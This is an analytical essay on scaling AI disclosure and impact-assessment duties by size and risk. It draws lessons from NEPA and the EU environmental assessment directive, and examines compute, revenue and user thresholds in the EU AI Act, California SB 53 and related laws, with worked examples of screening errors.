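# Scaling Disclosure and Assessment Duties for AI Deployments by Size and Risk

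## How environmental law came to grade assessment duties, and how AI law borrowed the idea

Laws on artificial intelligence increasingly require organisations to account for an AI system before or while they use it. A disclosure duty requires an organisation to tell a regulator, the public or the people affected that a system exists and what it does. An assessment duty also requires the organisation to examine the system's likely effects and record its findings before it decides to use the system. Both duties apply to a deployment, meaning a particular organisation's particular use of an AI system, rather than to the underlying model. The same model can power a bakery's chatbot for opening hours and a city's tool for choosing which families to investigate for neglect. Few people would demand the same paperwork for both, so legislators divide the duty into tiers, from a simple listing to a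 full study, and set thresholds (numbers or verbal tests) that determine which tier applies to a deployment.

Environmental law has graded its assessment duties for more than fifty years, and many proposals for assessing AI derive from it, directly or through privacy law.

### The American statute and its three levels

Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 1969, and President Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970. It requires US federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement on "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The action may be an agency's own project, such as a dam, or it may be a permit or grant, so the duty also covers private pipelines and mines that need federal approval or money. The Act does not cover a factory that needs neither, however much it pollutes.

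The current sorting procedure appears in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*. An agency first asks whether it must write an environmental document. It need not if, for example, it has no legal discretion to weigh environmental factors in the decision. Next it looks for a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that the agency has already determined normally has no significant effect. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* gives routine maintenance as a typical case. It also notes that before staff rely on an exclusion, some agencies ask only for an administrative sign-off, while others ask for a written explanation.

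An action that fits no exclusion needs one of two documents. If the agency can reasonably foresee a significant effect, it must issue an environmental impact statement (EIS), an in-depth study of the consequences and the alternatives. If it foresees no such effect, or does not know, it prepares an environmental assessment (EA), a concise public document. The EA leads either to a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review, or to a decision that an EIS is necessary.

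The EA, the middle level of review, is a small study that an agency also uses to find out whether it needs a large one. If the agency doesn't know whether an action is significant, it prepares an EA unless an exclusion already covers the action.

NEPA requires agencies to consider environmental effects but does not mandate a particular result. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises agencies on the Act, restated this in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). An agency that has honestly described the loss of a wetland may still approve the project that drains it. Defenders of the design hope that officials will choose better if they must set out the damage and the alternatives in public.

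Amendments to the Act in June 2023 wrote the levels of review into the statute, added page limits and deadlines, and let one agency adopt another's exclusions. Until then, the detailed rules had come from regulations binding every agency, which the Council issued in 1978 under an executive order by President Carter. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Council concluded that without the order it may lack the power to bind other agencies, and an interim rule, also titled *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), removed the regulations effective 11 April 2025. The final version followed in January 2026.

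Each agency now works from its own procedures. Many published new ones within days of each other, around the end of June 2025. The Department of the Interior's handbook lists actions that normally need an EA or an EIS in one appendix and exclusions in another. Supporters told the Council that agencies can fit such procedures to their own programmes better than a single central rule could, while opponents expected uncertainty.

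The President signed a further change, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on 3 December 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). Before it passed, Jones reported in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (2026) that the package would tighten the timelines of NEPA reviews, and that critics feared it would narrow access to the courts. *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* (Gearino and Lavelle, 2026) reported that advocates of clean energy and of fossil fuels found common ground in the bill, while many environmental groups warned of disaster. The levels set out above are those of the statute as it stood in March 2026, before the new Act.

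### The European Directive and its two annexes

The European Union addressed the same problem later and took the opposite approach. Its Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, adopted in 1985 and now numbered 2011/92/EU, starts from a list of project types. Projects in Annex I, such as oil refineries, nuclear power stations, motorways and airports with a runway of 2,100 metres or more, always undergo a full assessment. Nobody has to show that a particular refinery will do harm for the assessment to be required.

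Annex II lists projects that may or may not need a full assessment, such as wind farms, shopping centres and holiday villages. The member state decides which ones do through a short initial check called screening. It may examine projects one by one, set its own thresholds, or do both. Annex III sets the screening criteria, which are the characteristics of the project, the sensitivity of its location, and the type of impact it may have. For example, a pig farm with more than 3,000 places for full-grown production pigs falls under Annex I, while a smaller intensive pig farm falls under Annex II. Like NEPA, the Directive requires the authority to take the assessment into account but leaves it free to approve a damaging project.

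The American statute sets a general test of significance and lets agencies list actions that normally fall below it, while the Directive lists projects that always require assessment. The difference is not absolute, since agencies such as Interior also list actions that normally need a study. But it matters to anyone drafting a duty for AI, because the choice of list affects new kinds of deployment that nobody foresaw. A law that lists only dangerous uses will exempt such a deployment even if it is dangerous, and a law that lists only harmless uses will cover it even if it is harmless.

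### From environmental statements to algorithmic ones

Privacy law borrowed the idea before AI law did. The US E-Government Act of 2002 required federal agencies to write privacy impact assessments, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) later required a data protection impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights.

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, brought the idea to AI with *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), by Reisman, Schultz and colleagues. The paper explicitly used the EIS as one of its models and addressed public agencies that buy or build automated decision systems. Under its scheme, an agency first publishes its definition of such a system. This definition matters because the later requirements don't apply to systems outside it. The agency then discloses the purpose, reach and timetable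 of each system it has or wants, assesses each for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and plans how outside researchers will get access. The public can comment, and people who think the assessment is inadequate can challenge it. The agency must make all the disclosures before it commits itself.

Reisman and colleagues acknowledged that the EIS had by no means solved environmental degradation, though observers credited it with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and with informing the public. They also argued that a data protection assessment would not serve their purpose, because it has no built-in review by outside researchers and the organisation that writes it does not have to share it with the public.

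Three years later, in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2021) asked what would happen to such a duty inside private companies. Selbst gives the duty two goals. It should make builders think about effects early, while changes are still easy to make, and it should produce a record that regulators and the public can use later. Selbst expects the duty to improve design only in firms that feel a social obligation, because firms that merely want to comply will treat it as paperwork. The record has value in both kinds of firm, and Selbst sees it as what makes the regime worthwhile. He allows that some uses, such as facial recognition, may call for more aggressive regulation immediately, and he does not present assessment as the best conceivable regulation. Reformers may also get only one chance to pass a law, in which case a stopgap would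 waste it.

A draft of the same article, *An Institutional View of AIAs* (2021), sorts the existing proposals into three models. Those based on NEPA imply open-ended questions, public comment and a document that could run to hundreds of pages. Those based on the GDPR ask for comparably broad content, while Canada uses a quick questionnaire of about sixty questions. Their sponsors proposed these as rival designs, but they could as easily be tiers of a single system, with the questionnaire at the bottom determining who has to write the long document. The draft also gives an early warning that verbal thresholds such as "high risk" can cover more than they seem to. Commentators who read the official guidance on the GDPR concluded that almost every machine-learning system would need an assessment, and that showing an assessment to be unnecessary could itself require one.

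*Assembling Accountability*, also from 2021, by the research institute Data & Society, compares environmental, human rights and privacy assessments and identifies ten components they share. These include the event that triggers an assessment, the time frame, the assessors, public access and consultation, and the forum to which the assessed party must answer. None of the schemes for algorithms that Data & Society examined had adequately addressed all ten.

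Its most useful distinction is between impacts and harms. An impact is something an institution has chosen to measure, such as a hiring tool's different error rates for men and women. The harm is that a woman is unfairly denied a job. An assessment can show good results on the impacts it measures and still miss the harm. One reason to expect this with AI is that a system can injure people while working exactly as its designers specified. Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it misidentifies someone. It can also frighten people away from a demonstration even if it never makes a mistake, and an accuracy test would not detect that harm.

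### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

Pollution often harms many people slightly, and few of them lose enough to sue or even notice. Harm from a biased hiring tool or an opaque credit model can also be spread across many people and go unnoticed, because a rejected applicant seldom knows how the system scored anyone else. In both fields, the party proposing a project knows the most about it. Selbst argues that impact assessment suits this situation, in which the effects are unknown and hard to measure, the builders have the expertise but little incentive to estimate them, and the public has no other way to find out.

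NEPA addresses the conflict of interest that arises when a project's sponsor assesses its own project. Since 2023 the sponsor may draft the environmental document, but the U.S. Code requires the agency to supervise the drafting, evaluate the result independently and take responsibility for its contents. A private AI deployment often has no agency to oversee the assessment. It often has no permit either, and the permit decision determines when an environmental review takes place. For public bodies, Reisman and colleagues used procurement in place of a permit, but they recognized that this would miss some systems. The data company Palantir had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. Their scheme therefore covers a system regardless of how the agency acquires it.

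The resemblance between environmental and AI assessment weakens further once a system is running. An approved bridge stays close to its drawings, but an AI system's developer (the organisation that builds it) can replace the model overnight, and its deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) can give it a new task. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, argue that AI documentation has inherited the limits of the EIS without its strengths, such as the duty to answer every public comment. Their example is BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combined several models with safety classifiers, some of which depended on user feedback. A report on one component on one date would explain little about how the whole system behaved. They want designers to keep updating the document and to log the changes. This seems right, but a duty to reassess the system at every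 change would overwhelm a deployer that updates weekly, so the drafter also needs a threshold for which changes require reassessment.

Software also has no fixed site. Environmental law relies heavily on location to decide how much assessment a project needs, since a car park can do more harm beside a nesting ground than beside a motorway. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the setting in which a system is used, including who is subject to it and what happens to them as a result. That setting can't be checked on a map, and a deployer can describe it in more or less favourable terms.

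A hiring tool can be copied for almost nothing, so a thousand employers might adopt the same one within a month, whereas a second dam costs roughly as much as the first and needs its own approval. If each employer must assess the tool separately, they will write much the same document a thousand times. But if each is too small to cross the threshold for assessment, nobody will examine a flaw that shuts the same applicants out everywhere. NEPA has a partial answer in the programmatic document, a study of a whole programme that later reviews can rely on. The U.S. Code lets an agency rely on this study for five years without re-examining the analysis, unless substantial new circumstances arise, and after that only if the agency checks that the analysis remains valid. In an AI version, the developer would assess the system once and each deployer would add what is particular to its own use. Five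 years is far too long for software, though, so new circumstances would have to trigger most reassessments.

### Two errors

Any rule that sorts deployments before anyone has studied them will require assessments of some harmless deployments and let some harmful ones through without an assessment. Needless assessments burden the deployer and make people wait longer for a useful system, while missed harms fall on the people the system treats badly, who usually had no say in setting the threshold.

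Lowering one error tends to raise the other because a threshold has to rely on a proxy for harm that is visible beforehand, such as the number of people affected, and harmful and harmless deployments overlap on any such proxy. In an invented population of 1,000 deployments, 50 are harmful. A threshold of 10,000 people affected catches 200 deployments, 35 of them harmful, so 165 harmless deployments are assessed and 15 harmful ones are missed. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 people catches 500 deployments, 45 of them harmful. Only 5 harmful deployments are now missed, but 455 harmless ones are assessed, so catching 10 more harmful deployments requires assessing 290 more harmless ones.

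Whether lowering the threshold is worthwhile depends on quantities that the threshold does not include. Let *p* be the share of newly covered deployments that are harmful, *e* the chance that an assessment prevents the harm, *h* the size of the harm and *c* the cost of an assessment. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile when *p* × *e* × *h* is greater than *c*. In the example, *p* is 10 in 300. If an assessment costs $20,000 and prevents the harm one time in four, the average harm has to exceed $2.4 million to justify the lower threshold. A $500 questionnaire would reduce that figure to $60,000 if it worked as often, which is doubtful.

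People who want lighter duties tend to think that *e* is small and that *c* is larger than it looks, since assessors who must read 500 documents will read each one less carefully. Those who want heavier duties answer that *h* can be ruinous for the person affected, that the same flaw may recur in every copy of a system, and that nobody can learn the true value of *p* without examining deployments below the threshold. A better proxy for harm would reduce both errors, but finding one requires information that also takes time and money to gather. Screening and the EA are meant to gather a little of that information with limited effort before anyone decides whether to gather more.

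## Setting numerical thresholds: computing power, revenue, users and people affected

Numerical thresholds are easier to apply than terms like "high risk", which lawyers can argue about for months. A company can usually find out in an afternoon whether its revenue exceeded $500 million last year. Numerical thresholds also help developers plan, which is difficult when they don't know the criteria. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of the most advanced models on criteria it had not specified.

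Legislators use numerical thresholds as proxies for other things they care about. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, stands in for what the model can do. Revenue stands in for the ability to pay for compliance, the number of users for reach, and the number of people affected for total harm. Each proxy fails in some cases, and anyone designing a duty needs to know which ones.

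### The numbers now in force

The EU's AI Act measures the computing power used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, is classed as having "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that the developer can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold this way, for example because of its reach, which the Act presumes once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose.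 In July 2025 the news site The Stack reported that at least 201 models exceeded it and another 126 might.

These rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

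The EU's reasons for choosing 10²⁵ operations have to be partly inferred. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the best-known model on the market when negotiators settled the text in December 2023. A threshold at about half that figure covered GPT-4 and few other models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists four models above the threshold at the end of that year.

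The American figure is ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ to cover models that did not exist yet, and Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, noted that no developer had officially reported such a model by July 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California legislators had already used the number in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recall that most supporters of the bill defended 10²⁶ as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. They add that nothing in the machine-learning literature identifies models of that size as likely to cause a catastrophe.

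California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, keeps the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a revenue test. Any developer that has trained a model above that threshold, or started to, must publish a report when it releases one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, originally had a spending test instead, covering developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for such models. Amendments in 2026 aligned it with California's computing and revenue thresholds, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Neither statute includes a calculation to support the $500 million figure.

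The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the best-explained threshold. A platform or search engine becomes "very large" at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, a tenth of the population, and must then assess its systemic risks every year and pay for an independent audit. If the population changes enough, the European Commission must adjust the figure to keep it at a tenth. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, put the Commission in charge of supervising AI systems that are very large platforms or are built into one, citing their reach and potential for large societal harm.

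The same regulation added company-size thresholds to the AI Act. A small or medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The new class of small mid-caps raises these limits to 750 staff, €150 million and €129 million. Each is exactly three times the older figure, which suggests that the new limits came from multiplying the old ones rather than from measuring compliance costs. The stated reason for the class is that growing companies struggle with administrative burdens when they suddenly face the rules for large ones. ACT, a trade association that lobbied for it, lists the benefits as simpler technical documentation, a quality management system scaled to the company, and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under supervision. Much of this will matter only once the duties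 for high-risk uses start, which is now 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### What training compute measures

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and this is a large part of its appeal. For the usual kind of language model, the formula is roughly

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much calculation again. That makes six operations per parameter per token.

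Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model of similar size, took 3.8 × 10²⁵. The developer in this example would reach California's threshold if it trained the same model on about 42 trillion tokens, and could stay below the EU's by keeping the 15 trillion tokens and reducing the model to about 110 billion parameters.

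Critics sometimes understate the case for using training compute as a threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, that regulators can define and verify it fairly easily, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers because training costs so much. Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Screening serves the same purpose in environmental law.

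The computing-power filter still misses some large models, partly because the formula includes only the parameters that are active for each token. Many recent models have numerous specialised parts and use only a few of them for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time needs only 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. It falls below both thresholds even though it is larger than the model in the worked example.

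Distillation opens a wider gap. A developer trains a large model and then trains a small one on its outputs, which gives the small model much of the large one's skill with relatively little computing power. A 20-billion-parameter student that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eighth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini probably fell under that threshold, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. The threshold would probably have missed o3-mini whether or not it was distilled. New York's bill, as the legislature first passed it, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

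Developers also do more of the work after the main training run than they used to. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, people usually assumed that about 99% of a model's budget went into pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated that later training took 10% to 20% and expected that share to grow. Caputo (2025) warns that rules based on the scale of pretraining become weaker as progress comes from other sources. To account for this shift, the EU law counts pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, and the California law counts a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

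Work by a second company is harder to cover with a compute threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the model in the worked example, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a company could use 10²⁵ operations to improve it, equal to the EU threshold, without exceeding that limit. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies another gap, model expansion, in which a developer enlarges an existing model instead of starting again.

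Neither law counts the computation done when people use the model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model uses 8 × 10¹⁴ operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 8 × 10¹⁷ if it reasons for a million tokens. On hard problems the longer reasoning often produces a much better answer, but the training figure stays at 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The training figure also doesn't reflect what a hundred small models can gain by working in parallel on parts of one task.

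Some questions about how to count training compute have no obvious answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a failed run that the developer restarts from a saved copy counts twice, and what happens if a model keeps learning after release. Two states could answer differently, so that the same model would fall under one law and not the other even though both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

### How a fixed line ages

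A compute threshold goes out of date for two reasons. Training runs get bigger, so more models cross it every year, including many that are no longer remarkable. Methods also improve, so a given ability needs less compute, and models below the threshold come to do what only models above it could do before.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the EU's threshold, and could not rule out 22 more. Much of that uncertainty arises because some developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch estimates it from test scores. When Epoch checked this method against models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Its figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10²⁵, so with an error of that size the model could actually fall below the threshold. Regulators therefore need developers' own records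 to apply it.

Kumar and Manning forecast the counts by projecting total global spending on training compute and dividing it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets, were as follows.

| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
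| At least a tenth of the largest model's compute, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar forecast for the 10²⁶ threshold. It identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above that threshold. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. Both forecasts cover prominent public models worldwide, so they include some not offered in Europe. Epoch also leaves out variants that developers make by further training, which a law might count separately.

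The number of models above the threshold matters because people have to read the reports on them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With 77 models above the threshold, each person would have about two. That is manageable if most of the models are old and well understood, but under the median forecast each person would have between four and five by 2028.

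The last row of the table shows an alternative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest model's compute. It rises as the largest model grows and catches about 15 new models a year throughout. Regulators would like the steady workload, but whether the threshold serves the public depends, as Kumar and Manning recognise, on whether danger comes from a model's absolute size or from its lead over the others. A model that can help an amateur culture a pathogen can still do so after somebody trains a bigger one, yet a moving threshold would release it from scrutiny. If the concern is abilities that nobody has yet learned to test for or defend against, the newest models are the right ones to watch. Both concerns are real, so there is a case for keeping a light duty at the fixed threshold and attaching the heavy one to the moving threshold.

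### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude from these problems that the law should regulate large developers rather than individual models. Their illustrative test would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect only five to ten American firms to be at the frontier, and expect that list to change much more slowly than the technology.

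They think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. Regulators can approve each drug because nothing the manufacturer does later makes a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. But a bank's safe product can turn risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI company might hire a saboteur, use an unreleased model to trade on the financial markets, or let a foreign government steal an algorithm, and a duty that applies model by model would be poorly suited to any of these.

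They also reject the alternative of writing the dangerous ability itself into the test. A duty that applied only to models with a known ability to deceive, for instance, would give developers a reason not to look for that ability. Any assessment duty that starts when an organisation discovers a problem creates the same incentive.

A spending test also has gaps. It misses a developer that spends little because it distils a strong model from someone else's, and it depends on what accountants classify as research. Ball and Ramakrishnan also exclude narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, which limits their proposal's use for most deployments. A firm's size reveals little about what it does with a particular system. A large supermarket, for example, may use AI only to forecast demand for lettuce. Their argument is stronger for the developers of the most powerful models, and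 California has already moved in their direction. SB 53 uses a model's compute to decide which developers are covered and revenue to decide how much they must do, and it regulates companies' procedures as well as their models.

### Where revenue, users and people affected fail

Revenue is a reasonable guide to which organisations can afford a compliance department, but a poor guide to how much harm their AI could do. A laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything, so under SB 53 it could train a model as powerful as its richest competitor's without having to publish a risk framework. A public agency has no revenue in the ordinary sense, so a revenue test would exempt a welfare office that uses AI to cut off benefits. The EU's company size classes mostly avoid this problem, because a small company's recruitment tool is still high-risk and the company's size only reduces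 the paperwork.

Counting users requires a definition of a user. Zalando, an online fashion shop that also hosts other sellers, argued that only about 30 million people a month should count as users under the Digital Services Act, based on those sellers' share of its sales. The Commission counted all 83 million visitors, because Zalando could not show which of them had seen the other sellers' offers. The EU's General Court sided with the Commission in September 2025. Counting is harder for AI developers, because one business customer may build a model into a product with millions of users whom the developer never sees.

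Many AI systems put people other than their users at risk. For example, 300 caseworkers may use a tool that scores two million benefit claimants. A threshold for deployments should count people such as these claimants, but none of the laws above does.

The number of people affected doesn't measure how badly a system affects them. Expected harm is the number of people multiplied by the chance of harm and by its size. Suppose a music app serves 10 million people and gives one in a hundred a bad evening, a harm valued at $1 per person. The total is $100,000. Now suppose a tool screens 5,000 families for child neglect and wrongly flags one in a hundred. If each of the 50 wrongful investigations does $100,000 of harm, the total is $5 million. A threshold of 10,000 people would require an assessment of the music app but not of the screening tool.

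### Small projects in sensitive places

Ireland used area to set thresholds for projects in Annex II of the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive. It required an assessment for peat extraction above 50 hectares, new forestry above 70, and the conversion of uncultivated land to intensive farming above 100. The European Commission took Ireland to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled against Ireland in 1999 (*Commission v Ireland*, C-392/96).

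The Court accepted that a country may use thresholds, but objected that Ireland had considered only size. Even a small project can have significant effects if its location is sensitive to the slightest alteration. One example was the Burren, a limestone landscape in the west of Ireland, where farmers had cleared a good deal of land for pasture without a single assessment, removing limestone pavement, plants and archaeological remains. The Court also held that Ireland had failed to account for the combined effect of many small projects. The same problem arises when AI systems are split into smaller ones.

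Drafters who follow the Court would keep the numerical threshold for an AI duty in ordinary settings, but remove it or lower it steeply where someone could lose a home, a child or their liberty because of a mistake. They would therefore need to list the risky uses as well as set a number.

### Choosing a line

A designer should begin by plotting existing deployments by the number of people affected, using a logarithmic scale because the numbers run from dozens to millions. A simple disclosure duty can supply the data, which is one reason to introduce it before the assessment duty. If the plot has a gap, a threshold set there will produce few disputes because few deployments are near it.

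The next step is to try several thresholds and count both types of error for each. This example reuses the invented population of 1,000 deployments, 50 of them harmful. Suppose 60 of the deployments that reach fewer than 3,000 people are in sensitive settings, and 6 of those 60 are harmful.

| Who must be assessed | Deployments assessed | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
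| Over 10,000 people | 200 | 35 | 15 | 165 |
| Over 3,000 people | 320 | 41 | 9 | 279 |
| Over 1,000 people | 500 | 45 | 5 | 455 |
| Over 3,000 people, or any size in a sensitive setting | 380 | 47 | 3 | 333 |

Lowering the threshold from 10,000 people to 3,000 requires 20 more assessments for each additional harmful deployment caught, and lowering it from 3,000 to 1,000 requires 45. Adding the sensitive settings requires only 10, and the combined rule catches more harm than the 1,000-person threshold with 120 fewer assessments. These figures are made up, but regulators should make the same comparison with real ones.

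In practice, designers can estimate the harm below a threshold by assessing a random sample of the deployments there, but a small sample can mislead them. If 9 of the 680 deployments below the 3,000-person threshold are harmful, a sample of 50 will include none of them about half the time, and the designers may conclude that the threshold is safe. A sample of 200 will miss all nine about one time in 23.

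If a $20,000 assessment becomes mandatory at 3,000 people, an organisation takes on the full cost as soon as it reaches that number, and some organisations will stay just below it. Giving them time to adjust helps. A European company normally loses its status as a small or medium-sized enterprise only after exceeding the limits for two years running, and a newly designated very large platform has four months before its main duties apply. A middle tier also helps, although the small mid-cap class only moves part of the sudden increase in duties from 250 staff to 750. The AI Act treats its threshold as a presumption, so a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model doesn't belong in the stricter category.

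Finally, the law needs to set a date for reviewing the threshold and say who can change it. In the EU, the Commission can revise the compute threshold by itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*), but there is no firm date for a review. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.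 The July amendments did not change the rules for general-purpose models.

In California, by contrast, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can act on the advice. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) advises the Commission to hold regular reviews with expert groups. A drafter could combine the two arrangements by letting an agency change the threshold within limits set by the legislature, and requiring it to publish a decision every year with the number of models or deployments above and below the threshold. The agency should also have to give reasons for leaving the threshold unchanged, since the effect of a fixed threshold changes every year.

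## Listing high-risk uses and wording the test

Legislators who want stricter rules for a child-neglect tool than for a music app must describe the uses that concern them, because numerical thresholds can't identify sensitive settings. They can write a closed list of high-risk uses, a list that allows exceptions when a deployer justifies them, or a set of warning signs that triggers an assessment when enough are present. In each case, the few words that link a system's output to a decision about a person largely determine how many deployments fall into the high-risk tier.

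### The EU's closed list

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. The list covers only specific uses within each area. Under essential services, for example, it includes tools that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits, tools that score creditworthiness, and tools that price life and health insurance. A tool that prices home insurance is not on the list, however many people it affects. The European Commission can add uses within the eight areas by itself, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation.

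The high-risk entries refer to a system's intended purpose, which the developer states in its instructions and marketing. A general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose, so a benefits office that uses one to rank claims has changed its purpose and takes on the developer's duties. Under the amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the original developer must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore free the developer from helping the office, which would still have to meet the developer's duties.

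AI also counts as high-risk under product-safety law if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and EU law requires a third party to check the product's conformity. The July amendments narrowed the term "safety component" because legislators thought the old definition was unclear and risked covering too much. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control does not qualify.

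Lift software that assigns cars to floors to shorten waiting times is now clearly outside the definition, while software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger is inside it. Software that adjusts the braking to save energy is a harder case. Its purpose is efficiency, but the amendments keep a rule that any system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts. The new text therefore removes only systems that have no safety purpose and are harmless when they fail. Many of those arguably fell outside the old definition too, so developers mainly gain certainty about what is covered. A separate amendment may matter more. It takes AI in machinery out of most of the Act and requires the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

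The amendments also postponed the duties for Annex III uses by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Products already on the market by the new dates also get a grace period. For example, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a recruitment tool before December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, provided it does not significantly change the design. This gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes.

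### The American presumption

The US government took a different approach for its own agencies. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them, issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum combined a general definition of AI that affects rights or safety with lists of uses that agencies had to presume met the definition.

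Some commenters on the draft wanted an exhaustive list of consequential decisions, and others wanted tiers like the EU's. OMB refused, arguing in its reply to comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), that the technology was changing quickly, that the government's work was too varied for any list to be complete, and that the risk of a use depended heavily on context. When choosing which uses to list, OMB considered whether a federal agency was likely to undertake them and whether they were concrete enough for specific safeguards. It put the lists in an appendix to make them easier to update.

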